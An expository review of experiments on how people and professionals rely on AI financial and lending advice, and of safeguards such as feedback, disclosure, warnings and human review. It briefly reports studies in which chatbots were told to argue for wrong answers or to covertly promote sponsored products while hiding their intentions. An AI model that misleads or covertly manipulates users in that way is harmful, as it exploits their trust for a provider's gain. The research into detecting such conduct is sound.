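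In this example, the arrangements are equally good when 70% of recommendations are sound. Above that level, automation is better because clients lose more by rejecting good recommendations than they save by rejecting bad ones. Below it, clients do better if they have to act on each recommendation themselves. The threshold depends on how well clients can tell good advice from bad. If they followed both equally often, every arrangement would break even at 60%, and a default would only magnify the gain or loss.

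A default also removes a chance for the client to catch an error. If Schwab's clients had had to move the money themselves, some might have refused because they didn't want so much cash, even without knowing that the firm's bank profited from it.

Clients can still check what a default has done, and many participants in the ten-week experiment did. But checking is not enough to catch a mistake. When participants chose for themselves, they put 14% of their money into asset D, so many would probably have accepted a software recommendation to invest in it.

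A default is easiest to justify when the software is restoring a target that the client has already approved. The client can compare the portfolio with that target, and a single mistaken trade is usually small and easy to reverse. Changing the target or moving money into the provider's own products is riskier, because the client has no agreed figure to check against and the provider may benefit from the change. Asking for explicit consent in those cases would let clients refuse, but some would ignore good recommendations.

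## Putting a human adviser between the AI and the client

A client who doesn't want to check an AI's recommendations can pay a human adviser to do it. When the adviser has the final say, they see the AI's output and decide what to tell the client. They may make the advice better or worse. The client may also follow the advice more closely because it comes from a person, even if that person has added nothing to it.

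Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz measured both effects at one of Germany's largest savings banks in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. In 2021 the bank was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans to strangers. These loans pay high interest, but investors can lose their money if the borrower defaults. The researchers used real past loans from a lending website, so they knew which borrowers had repaid.

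### What 27 bankers did with an AI's ratings

The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans. It used seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income and job, to predict whether the borrower would default. Its predictions were correct for about 73% of the loans it had not seen in training.

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans using the same seven facts. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-level scale and recommended for or against investing. They then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. Two of each banker's recommendations, one made before seeing the AI's rating and one made after, earned €10 each if correct.

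The bankers took the ratings into account but did not always adopt them. Their recommendations agreed with the AI's about 58% of the time at first and 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This doesn't establish that the bankers matched the AI, because the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better.

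The researchers then chose ten loans to show customers. For each one, they used the advice that bankers had given most often after seeing the AI's rating.

| Number of loans | AI's recommendation | Bankers' recommendation | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Invest | Invest | Repaid |
| 2 | Don't invest | Don't invest | Defaulted |
| 1 | Invest | Invest | Defaulted |
| 1 | Don't invest | Don't invest | Repaid |
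| 1 | Don't invest | Invest | Repaid |
| 1 | Invest | Don't invest | Repaid |

The AI and the bankers were each right about seven loans. The bankers corrected one of the AI's mistakes but made a new one. A customer with a single banker might get worse advice than the bankers gave as a group, because taking their most common answer removes some individual errors.

### Customers followed the banker more closely

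In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited customers at two of the bank's branches, and 130 gave usable answers. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and again with it. The researchers drew 20 customers by lottery and paid each the result of one randomly chosen decision.

The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from an AI, and 42 that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had the final say. They told the other 43 only about the bank manager, but gave them the same advice as the second group.

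Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they heard about a banker working with an AI than when they heard about an AI alone. This estimate adjusts for things like age and the customer's first decision. A simpler comparison uses the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave the same risk rating and recommendation:

| Source the customer heard about | Decisions matching the advice before seeing it | After seeing it |
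|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 69% | 68% |
| Banker working with an AI | 66% | 79% |

On these loans, the AI's advice had almost no net effect on how many decisions matched it, while the same advice from a banker had a clear effect.

Mentioning a human does not always do this. The Ontario experiment found no significant difference between advice from an AI and advice from a human using AI. Kapadia and colleagues labelled the same recommendation as coming from an expert, an AI or an online community, and separately varied the writing style. The expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but the writing style had more influence on how people judged the message. The savings bank's customers were visiting their own branch, where a bank manager's name may mean more than a label on a screen.

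### Reassurance or a belief in better advice

Customers who heard only about the banker matched the advice about 5 points more often than those who heard about both the banker and the AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. If customers had thought that a banker and an AI would catch each other's mistakes, they should have followed the pair more closely than the banker alone.

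The descriptions of the advisers allow another explanation. Customers in both groups with a banker read that the banker's commission gave the banker no reason to mislead them. The AI group read about the AI's accuracy but received no such assurance. Some customers may have been responding to that assurance rather than to the banker's involvement.

A follow-up online experiment in the summer of 2024 made the descriptions more alike. The researchers analysed answers from 87 German speakers who saw the same ten loans and received identical advice. Some believed the advice came from an AI and others from a banker who had used one, and everyone read that it was right about 70% of the time. Decisions matched the banker's advice 71% of the time and the AI's 65%. After adjustments, the gap was 7.1 percentage points and statistically significant, but about half as large as at the bank.

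Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed that a banker with an AI would be right 76% of the time, an AI alone 69% and a banker alone 65%. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the gap. Emotional trust, which the researchers measured by asking how comfortable and content participants felt about relying on the adviser, explained more. Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, those with a banker reported more emotional trust, and participants who reported more of it followed the advice more often.

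Emotional reassurance is therefore the best-supported explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. Participants answered these questions after making their decisions, and people who have just relied on an adviser may say they felt comfortable doing so. Participants' answers about the adviser's competence were also inconsistent, so the researchers could have failed to detect that participants believed the advice was better.

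### What the extra reliance was worth

The researchers estimate that involving a banker raised customers' final payoffs by 45% compared with AI alone. The analysis used the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to total losses, so the estimate does not mean that customers had 45% more money. On the logarithmic scale, falling from €100 to nothing counts more than eight times as much as rising from €100 to €173.

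Almost all of the gain came from riskier loans. Two of the four loans with identical advice were risky, both advisers recommended against them, and both borrowers defaulted. A customer who followed the advice kept €100 on each of those loans instead of losing it. On the two safer loans, following the advice earned €23 and €17. Across the four loans, following was worth an average of €60:

*(€100 + €100 + €23 + €17) ÷ 4 = €60*

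If the 11-point difference in matching was the same on every loan, the banker's involvement was worth about €6.60 per loan to customers. The same extra reliance would have cost them that amount if the advice had been wrong on all four loans.

The study provides little evidence on how customers respond to a banker's bad advice. Its main estimate effectively compares customers who received the same advice on the same loan, so it depends mostly on four loans, and the advice on all four was right. The online experiment included three wrong recommendations, but its results combine them with the seven correct ones. Reassurance from a banker's presence probably works for bad advice too, since it doesn't depend on what the banker recommends.

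The full set of advice was also less valuable than its 70% accuracy suggests. A customer who followed every banker recommendation would have averaged €111 per loan, almost the same as a customer who invested in all ten. A customer who always followed the AI would have averaged €107. Both advisers recommended against a loan that would have turned €100 into €231, and that one mistake offset several correct answers. Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it. Payoffs also became less variable, so customers who dislike risk may still have been better off.

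The researchers make a reasonable case for involving a human even when that doesn't improve the advice. People who distrust algorithms miss out on good recommendations, and a banker can persuade them to act. On the four loans above, sound advice from the AI alone had almost no effect. The researchers acknowledge that a banker could increase over-reliance on poor advice, and they urge firms to keep monitoring the advice's quality.

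The main comparison had only 87 customers, who were choosing an unfamiliar investment a year before ChatGPT appeared. The 2024 experiment suggests the effect has persisted, but it also used a loan-scoring model rather than a chatbot. Merkle found that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a professional's, so adding a human's name to a chatbot's advice might have less effect.

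### When professionals improve on the AI

A client's extra confidence is justified only if the professional catches the AI's errors. Much of the recent evidence comes from lending, where firms record both the AI's recommendation and the human's decision.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI make lending decisions alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought back loan officers. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. An officer interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms.

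The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. The officers also approved 27% more credit on average than the AI recommended, at an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%. If the company could have lent the extra money to someone else, the officers may have added little or no profit. The comparison also assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms.

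The study is more informative about when officers help. They added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would support the business or why the borrower had been involved in a lawsuit. Each kind of information was associated with an extra profit of about 0.2 to 0.5% of the amount lent.

Officers did worse when they came from the same hometown as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These and similar conflicts of interest were associated with a loss of about 0.6 to 1% of the amount lent. Officers also did worse at peak hours, around national holidays and on complex cases, where the AI's ability to process data should have been most useful. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

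In July 2024 the company began explicitly considering loan quality when it evaluated its officers. Afterwards, the officers' personal knowledge of borrowers added more value and their conflicts of interest did less damage, but the losses linked to fatigue and distrust of the AI grew. Making professionals more accountable for results may therefore encourage them to gather better information without making them better at using the AI.

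Professionals can also improve on an accurate AI by overriding it only rarely. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment with loan evaluators. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was usually right, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The gains came from a few cases in which the algorithm's main reasons seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators who could see those reasons did not override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override, so they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

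In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found something similar at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both the machine's explanation and a lot of information about the borrower. They could then compare the two and spot what the machine had missed.

### When professionals defer, or make poor use of the AI

Other professionals have been much worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether it came from the fair AI or the biased one. A supervisor who saw only the 55% might mistake so many rejections for independent judgment. EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the research for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight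 alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Professionals can also underuse good information. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real loan applications. An AI's risk score already captured everything useful the specialists knew, so ideal use of the score would have raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but seeing it raised their accuracy by only about 2 points. Less experienced specialists were less accurate without the AI but improved more with it, perhaps because they had fewer habits to fall back on.

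An adviser with no extra information is likely to make good software's advice worse by overriding it. In *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on the harder cases, which a firm might be most inclined to send to a human.

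Time limits how much a professional can check. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied reports by US stock analysts before and after the data provider FactSet added a generative AI tool in December 2023. After the change, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more sources and covered 24% more topics than would otherwise be expected. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex groups of companies, had small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day.

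A machine-learning model that used the same information did not become less accurate, which suggests that the analysts had more material than they could process. The researchers could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used the AI tool. Still, the result suggests a risk for firms that expect AI to let each adviser serve many more clients. An adviser who has to review 40 AI-written plans a day may give each one too little attention to find its mistakes.

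Some professionals may also have reasons to avoid learning why an AI recommends what it does. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans. They overrode the AI more often when an explanation showed that it penalised women or borrowers who were not white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. A financial adviser who earns commission might similarly prefer not to know why the software favours the firm's own funds.

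### Letting AI draft and an adviser challenge

Baeckström and Matkovskyy propose that an AI should write the first draft of a client's advice and a qualified professional should challenge or override it. In their study, human advisers responded more to differences between clients than the models did, which is a reason to try this. But no adviser saw a model's draft, so the study did not test the arrangement.

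Whether the adviser chooses a portfolio before or after seeing the AI's recommendation could matter a great deal. In the preprint, the most cautious version of Gemini recommended portfolios 1.15 steps safer than the advisers' on a seven-step scale. If an adviser chose a portfolio first and then moved 37% of the way towards Gemini's, the client's portfolio would be about 0.4 steps safer than the adviser's original choice. The 37% is the average weight people gave advice in the research Bailey and colleagues combined.

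Suppose instead that the adviser starts from Gemini's draft and moves only 37% of the way towards the portfolio they would have chosen alone. The result would be about 0.7 steps safer than that choice. Each step lowers the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year, so starting from Gemini's draft rather than the adviser's own portfolio would cost the client about 0.3 points a year. The 37% is only illustrative here, because nobody has measured how far advisers move from an AI's draft.

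An adviser would also find it hard to notice excessive caution. Lu's loan evaluators looked for reasons that contradicted one another, but a portfolio that is one step too safe can come with a consistent explanation. To catch this, the adviser would have to form a view of the client before reading the draft, which would use up some of the time the draft was meant to save. Advisers might also shift a good draft towards the kind of portfolio they hold themselves.

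The review must also be cheap, because a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove almost all of the human advantage that King's College London reported over the most cautious AI setup. A client who invested £100,000 for 20 years would finish with about £217,800, or £28,700 more than with the AI alone, if the review fully restored the human recommendation and cost only 0.3% a year, the fee that Vanguard's hybrid service charged. But if the AI's draft already matched what a good adviser would recommend, the client would pay the fee and gain only reassurance.

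Evidence from the Chinese loan officers suggests that advisers would be more useful gathering information from clients than reading drafts. The officers added the most when they learned something in the interview that the AI did not have. A financial adviser could find out that a client expects to support a parent or buy a house next year, then check whether the recommendation allows for it. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) registers a randomised trial that will compare an AI assistant alone, loan officers alone and loan officers with the assistant, and will examine when officers follow or ignore its advice.

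## What feedback, warnings and presentation change

A firm can also change what the client sees without changing the adviser or the decision. It might show how earlier advice turned out, disclose who profits from a recommendation, warn that the software can be wrong or explain how it reached its advice. Each of these could make people less likely to follow bad advice. But if they also become less likely to follow good advice, they may end up no better off. Few researchers have measured both effects, and some of the most informative experiments come from outside finance.

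### Telling people whether the advice was right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn to ignore a bad assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size would have the smoother surface. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

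Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The last three columns show how many participants switched to its answer in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

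| Experiment | People who talked to a chatbot | Feedback after each conversation | Participant's confidence on the final question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 203 students | Yes, for a random half | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | (the other half) | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
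| 4 | 140 US adults | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied more on a chatbot that had been right. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded more people than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), but chance could easily explain that gap.

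The chatbot's final answer in the third experiment was always wrong, so the 67% of people who accepted it after seeing the chatbot get four questions right gave up a correct answer. Participants had been 95% sure of that answer on average. Without feedback, only 38% accepted the same chatbot's wrong answer. Feedback therefore made people less likely to accept a wrong answer from a chatbot with a bad record, but more likely to accept a rare mistake from one with a good record. If half the participants had used each chatbot, about 44% would have accepted the wrong answer with feedback and 43% without it.

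Feedback helped participants judge which chatbot to trust, but not which of its answers were right. In the first experiment, the final advice was right for about half the participants. Participants accepted it 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant.

Knowing which adviser to believe is still valuable, because an adviser's record usually helps predict how good its next recommendation will be. During the first four conversations of that experiment, the share of participants who accepted the always-right chatbot's answer when it contradicted their own rose from 80% to 95%. For the always-wrong chatbot, it fell from 56% to 35%. The groups were small, but participants followed good advice more often and bad advice less often, which is what a safeguard should achieve. The danger for financial clients is that they may carry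 trust from one kind of question to another, so that someone whose chatbot has explained emergency funds well also trusts its choice of shares.

Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and feedback mainly reduced that reliance when the chatbot was wrong. They also had trouble working out why it was wrong. After the first experiment, those with the always-wrong chatbot thought it about equally likely that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. A client who notices bad advice may similarly be unable to tell a weak model from one set up to benefit its provider.

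### Why market returns teach much less

Feedback in these experiments was immediate and showed clearly who was right. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial advice often comes late, and that real-world results usually have several causes.

Feedback on a chatbot's answers can be much stronger evidence of its quality than feedback on an adviser's returns. Suppose a participant is trying to tell whether a chatbot is always right or right only half the time. Four correct answers in a row are 16 times as likely from the better chatbot, and a single wrong answer shows that it's the worse one. Now suppose an investor is trying to tell whether an adviser's portfolios beat a cheap index fund by an average of 2 percentage points a year or trail it by 2, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. The better adviser will beat the fund in about 58% of years and the worse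 one in about 42%.

*Evidence from four good years in a row = (0.58 ÷ 0.42)⁴ ≈ 3.6*

Four good years are therefore only 3.6 times as likely from the good adviser. An investor would need to see nine good years in a row to match the evidence from four quiz questions, and even the good adviser has less than a 1% chance of such a run. This also assumes the investor counts good and bad years fairly, which self-attribution makes less likely.

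Software could give better feedback on the parts of its advice that have a correct answer. It could show whether the recommended fund was the cheapest one tracking its index, or whether a trade brought the portfolio back to its target. Clients could learn from that within days, though they would learn nothing about the software's skill at predicting markets.

### Disclosing who pays for a recommendation

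Telling investors about a bank's financial interest did not protect them in the index fund experiment. An advance warning and labels on every sponsored title did little better in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book with the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them.

A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally sold them to 26.8% of participants. Active persuasion therefore added about 34 percentage points. The warning and labels removed about a sixth of that increase, though the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 1 point to a fall of about 12. The researchers tested the labels a few weeks later, on a separate group of people.

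In the transcripts, the chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly and briefly. Labels may have done so little because they can lead a reader to discount praise for a sponsored book but don't restore the appeal of a rival that the chatbot has played down. The same could happen if a chatbot labelled a bank's fund correctly but mentioned risks only when it described competing funds.

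The labels also had little effect on the chatbot's tactics, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. When the researchers later asked which books the chatbot had favoured, participants' average accuracy was 35% with labels and 18% without. Accuracy fell below 10% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, although this version also persuaded fewer people (40.7%). Clients are therefore unlikely to detect promotion if the provider does not disclose it.

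These findings don't show how disclosure affects the use of good advice. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so some would have suited the reader well. A label that put everyone off sponsored products would also put them off the good ones.

### Warnings about accuracy and risk

A general warning has an obvious weakness, which is that it applies equally to every recommendation. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, a client who would be right 60 times alone got 73.5 right by following 80% of sound advice and 70% of unsound advice. If a warning makes that client follow a quarter less of both, the score drops:

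*60 + (30 × 0.60) − (15 × 0.525) ≈ 70*

After a warning, the client follows bad advice a quarter less often but makes worse decisions. Most people also already know the information in such a warning, as the FCA found among young investors.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested disclaimers, but the study was too weak to support firm conclusions. Todkar asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The finance texts carried the words "This is general information, not financial advice" in small type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top or not at all. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Across all three subjects, the averages for the three disclaimer formats ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, and the differences were not significant.

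The average was 3.12 without a disclaimer. People evidently reported being influenced by a warning they had never seen, so their answers are a poor guide to what disclaimers do. One participant wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and Todkar argues that disclaimers can increase confidence in AI. Todkar's hypothesis is reasonable, but a few comments cannot establish it. The study also didn't vary the quality of the advice or require anyone to make a decision.

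Warnings could work better if they appeared only where something seemed wrong. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a second language model, by default one from a different company. The second model checks the reply for 14 kinds of problem, including unjustified certainty, invented facts and flattery. If it finds one, the extension adds a small notice under the reply, which the user can click for an explanation, and highlights the relevant passage where it can.

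For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users tried the extension in their everyday conversations. Nearly all said they became more aware of the potential harms of AI, but this did not necessarily change their behavior noticeably.

For financial advice, the second model's usefulness would depend largely on which mistakes it could detect. It might detect an invented fund or an overconfident forecast. It would be less likely to detect that a reply had let an old portfolio drift, because models from both OpenAI and Google made that mistake in the lifetime simulations. A reply without a notice could then look safer than it was.

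### A robo-adviser with a name and a face

Firms often give their software a name, a picture and a friendly manner. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, tested whether this helps people invest, using the disposition effect as their measure of mistakes:

*Disposition effect = share of gains sold − share of losses sold*

In the first experiment, in December 2019, 193 participants traded six assets over ten rounds. Each price rose by 6% or fell by 5% in every round, and some assets were more likely to rise than others, though nobody knew which. The asset with the highest price was the most likely to be a good one. Half the participants could ask a robo-adviser called Charles for help, and it always recommended buying the highest-priced asset and selling any others.

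Participants without Charles sold 20% of their gains and 14% of their losses, a disposition effect of 0.06. Those with Charles were more willing to sell losing assets. They sold 16% of their gains and 23% of their losses, a disposition effect of −0.07, and finished with an average of 2,137 units of experimental money, compared with 2,060 for those without Charles. They still used the advice only partly, since following the best strategy throughout would have produced a disposition effect of about −0.45.

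The second experiment, in June 2021, compared Charles with a plain button marked "Recommendation" that gave the same advice. Some of the 388 participants had to ask for the advice, and others received it automatically every round.

| | Charles, on request | Button, on request | Charles, automatic | Button, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests for advice | 3.1 | 5.5 | – | – |
| Never asked for advice | 29.5% | 12.5% | – | – |
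| Disposition effect | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Final portfolio (units) | 2,118 | 2,097 | 2,126 | 2,143 |

People asked Charles for advice much less often than they pressed the button. The effect on their trading was marginally significant, and it did not reduce their average earnings. When the advice arrived automatically, the human-like design made no difference to the disposition effect.

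Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like helper for advice threatens people's sense of independence. A simpler possible explanation is effort, because participants had to type a message to Charles but needed only one click to use the button. The researchers reply that people sent Charles about as many messages in total, counting small talk and other questions. That makes effort a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since someone happy to chat once may still not want to type the same request every round.

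Because the advice was always sound, people who asked for less of it could only miss out. With a bad adviser, the same reluctance to ask might have protected them. Sending advice automatically would overcome that reluctance, but it would also show everyone any bad recommendations.

### Conversation, writing style and source labels

A firm could also show only the recommendation, so that a fluent argument cannot mislead anyone. Jones and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by showing another 217 students only the chatbot's answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

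On the final question, where the advice was always wrong, 17% accepted a bare answer and 42% gave in after a conversation. But the earlier questions reveal the cost. Among students who received no feedback and whose first answer differed from the chatbot's:

| Form of advice | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
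| Bare answer | 25% | 32% | −7 points |

Removing the conversation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points and of right answers by 56. Students could also no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because hearing a false argument had let them find faults in it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they gave the right and wrong answers to different students.

The style of the writing matters as well as the amount. Kapadia and colleagues wrote the same financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online community. Some participants saw the matching source label, while others saw a false one or none, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from that of the label.

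The planner's style raised ratings of the advice's clarity, reasoning and relevance by 0.33 standard deviations compared with the AI style, and lowered concern about harm by 0.25. An "expert" label raised the clarity, reasoning and relevance ratings by 0.19 compared with no label, and ratings of how knowledgeable the source seemed by 0.23. Labels naming an AI or an online community had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The effects of style and label mostly added together, so a truthful label did not cancel out the influence of a professional tone.

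A chatbot can imitate a planner's style without having a planner's training or legal duties. A required "AI" label would show clients where the advice came from, but these results give little reason to expect it to make them more careful. The Ontario experiment also found no significant difference in investment choices between its source labels. Kapadia and colleagues did not test bad advice, so it remains unclear whether a professional style helps bad advice as much as good advice.

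### Explanations

An explanation can help a client check a recommendation, or it can just make the adviser sound competent. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, mostly tested explanations that could not help participants check the recommendation. They had 449 Americans run an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days, with real money depending on their profits. Each day, participants saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, they then saw a recommendation and could accept it or keep their own number.

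The recommendations were perfect for four days, and acceptance rose from 60% to 85.5%. On day 7 the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended ten cups, but it rained and nobody bought any. Acceptance fell to 61% the next day. The forecast had misled everyone, so one failure was a poor reason to stop following an adviser whose record had been perfect until then.

Participants saw the same recommendations but different descriptions of the algorithm behind them. After the failure, acceptance fell by 41% among those who read only that an algorithm had made the recommendation, by 21% among those who read that it was "90 percent" certain, and by 16% among those who read that it used their own past sales, market demand and data from other lemonade stands. A vaguer description that mentioned only the data from other stands made no significant difference.

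The more detailed explanations therefore reduced under-reliance. They may have prepared people for an occasional error or made the algorithm seem more thorough. But none would have helped anyone judge whether ten cups was the right number, and a provider could attach the same sentences to bad advice. Participants who received any explanation from the algorithm were willing to pay an average of 1.77 game coins for further advice, compared with 1.01 coins for those who received none, although the advice was identical. The experiment included only one bad recommendation, which nobody could have spotted, so it cannot show whether explanations would also keep people relying on a bad adviser.

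In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about defending chatbot users against manipulation, cites these experiments, along with evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of incorrect recommendations.

The two index funds in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues show the difference between an explanation that persuades an investor and one that the investor can check. A chatbot could truthfully tell an investor who puts in 45 units per period that fund B has the lower percentage fee, even though fund B is the worse choice at that amount. If it instead listed what each fund would leave after all fees, the investor could check the arithmetic in a minute. Investors have no similarly quick way to check a forecast that a company's shares will rise,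 so explaining the forecast is more likely to persuade them than to protect them from bad advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic agreement and makes people think. In experiments with one-off decisions, such steps have reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*.

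Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different forcing steps all failed to reduce the AI's influence. They did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need protection most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on a wrong AI when they had to consider why it might be mistaken. However, the steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating, and a client who finds an app tiresome can switch to one without such steps.

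Answering before seeing advice does not by itself stop people from abandoning correct answers. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and in the third experiment they had given a correct answer and felt sure of it. Without feedback, between 38% and 48% of those who talked to the chatbot still abandoned that answer. Participants in the lemonade game also chose before they saw any advice, so that game cannot show what answering first adds.

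What seems to matter is whether the first answer rests on knowledge. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot's record gave no clue to whether it was right. They estimated how often people switched to its answer, depending on how confident they had been in their own:

| Confidence in first answer | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
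| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Confident people accepted wrong advice much less often and right advice only slightly less often. A good safeguard would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not assign confidence at random. People may have been confident because they understood the question, and making someone write down a guess would not give them that understanding. In Osaka, by contrast, practice lowered the weight students gave to both the poor algorithm and the good one.

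Financial clients often know more about their own lives than about investments. Writing down when they will need the money and how large a loss they could bear may therefore protect them better than guessing which fund to buy. They could then more easily spot a recommendation that ignores those facts.

### The safeguards compared

In the table, "bad" and "good" advice mean advice that is worse or better than the person's own choice.

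| Safeguard | Effect on bad advice | Effect on good advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback on correct answers | People follow less from an adviser with a bad record, but more from one with a good record | People follow more as a reliable adviser's record grows | Fairly strong, but from quiz questions |
| Market returns as feedback | Luck can hide a bad adviser for years | People may leave a good adviser after bad luck | Fairly strong on how weak the signal is |
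| Disclosure of commercial interests | Little or no reduction | Unknown | Moderate: two large experiments, one on funds and one on e-books |
| General accuracy warning | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak: ratings from 52 people |
| Warnings on specific replies | More awareness, no clear change in behaviour | Unknown | Weak: 45 users over two weeks |
| Human-like design | Unknown | People ask for less of it | Moderate for requests, weak for investment results |
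| "AI" source label | No clear reduction | No clear reduction | Moderate: one experiment on choices, one on ratings |
| Bare answer instead of a conversation | People follow less | People follow much less | Moderate: a large effect in an unplanned comparison |
| Explanation that is easy to check | People follow less | Unknown | Moderate: five experiments outside finance |
| Explanation that only describes the algorithm | Unknown | Fewer people leave after one failure | Moderate: one paid game |
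| Answering first | Less in some experiments, no change in others | Unclear | Mixed, and mostly outside finance |

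## Designing and testing oversight that resists undeserved deference

The evidence for most of these safeguards is too thin for a firm to adopt one and assume that it works. A firm that has people review an AI's advice should measure whether they catch its mistakes. Take a firm whose AI drafts investment recommendations, which its advisers approve or override. It could test them in seven steps:

1. Set a benchmark for what counts as a wrong recommendation.
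2. Record the reviewer's own judgment before showing the AI's.
3. Decide which cases need review.
4. Plant known errors among the real cases.
5. Tell reviewers promptly how they did.
6. Log every override and score it.
7. Decide in advance how much wrong advice reviewers can accept before the arrangement counts as a failure.

The same steps suit loan applications and other work in which people review many similar recommendations. The steps are based on separate experiments, none of which tested the whole procedure.

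### Setting the benchmark

The firm needs a way to identify wrong recommendations without waiting years for market returns. Greubel and colleagues propose a dominance screen, under which a firm should not recommend a dominated product unless it documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. The US securities regulator has similarly told brokers that a more expensive product is not in a retail customer's best interest if everything else is equal.

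Software can run this check before a reviewer sees the recommendation. For the two funds in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a simple sum is enough:

*Relative cost = percentage fee + (purchase fee ÷ amount invested each period)*

For an investor who puts in 45 units per period, a shortcut that compares fees as percentages gives 13.4% for fund A and 16.3% for fund B, so fund A is better. At 100 units, the fees are 11% and 9%, so fund B is better. The shortcut always picks the right fund only because of the particular fees the researchers chose, so a real screen should calculate what each product would pay out.

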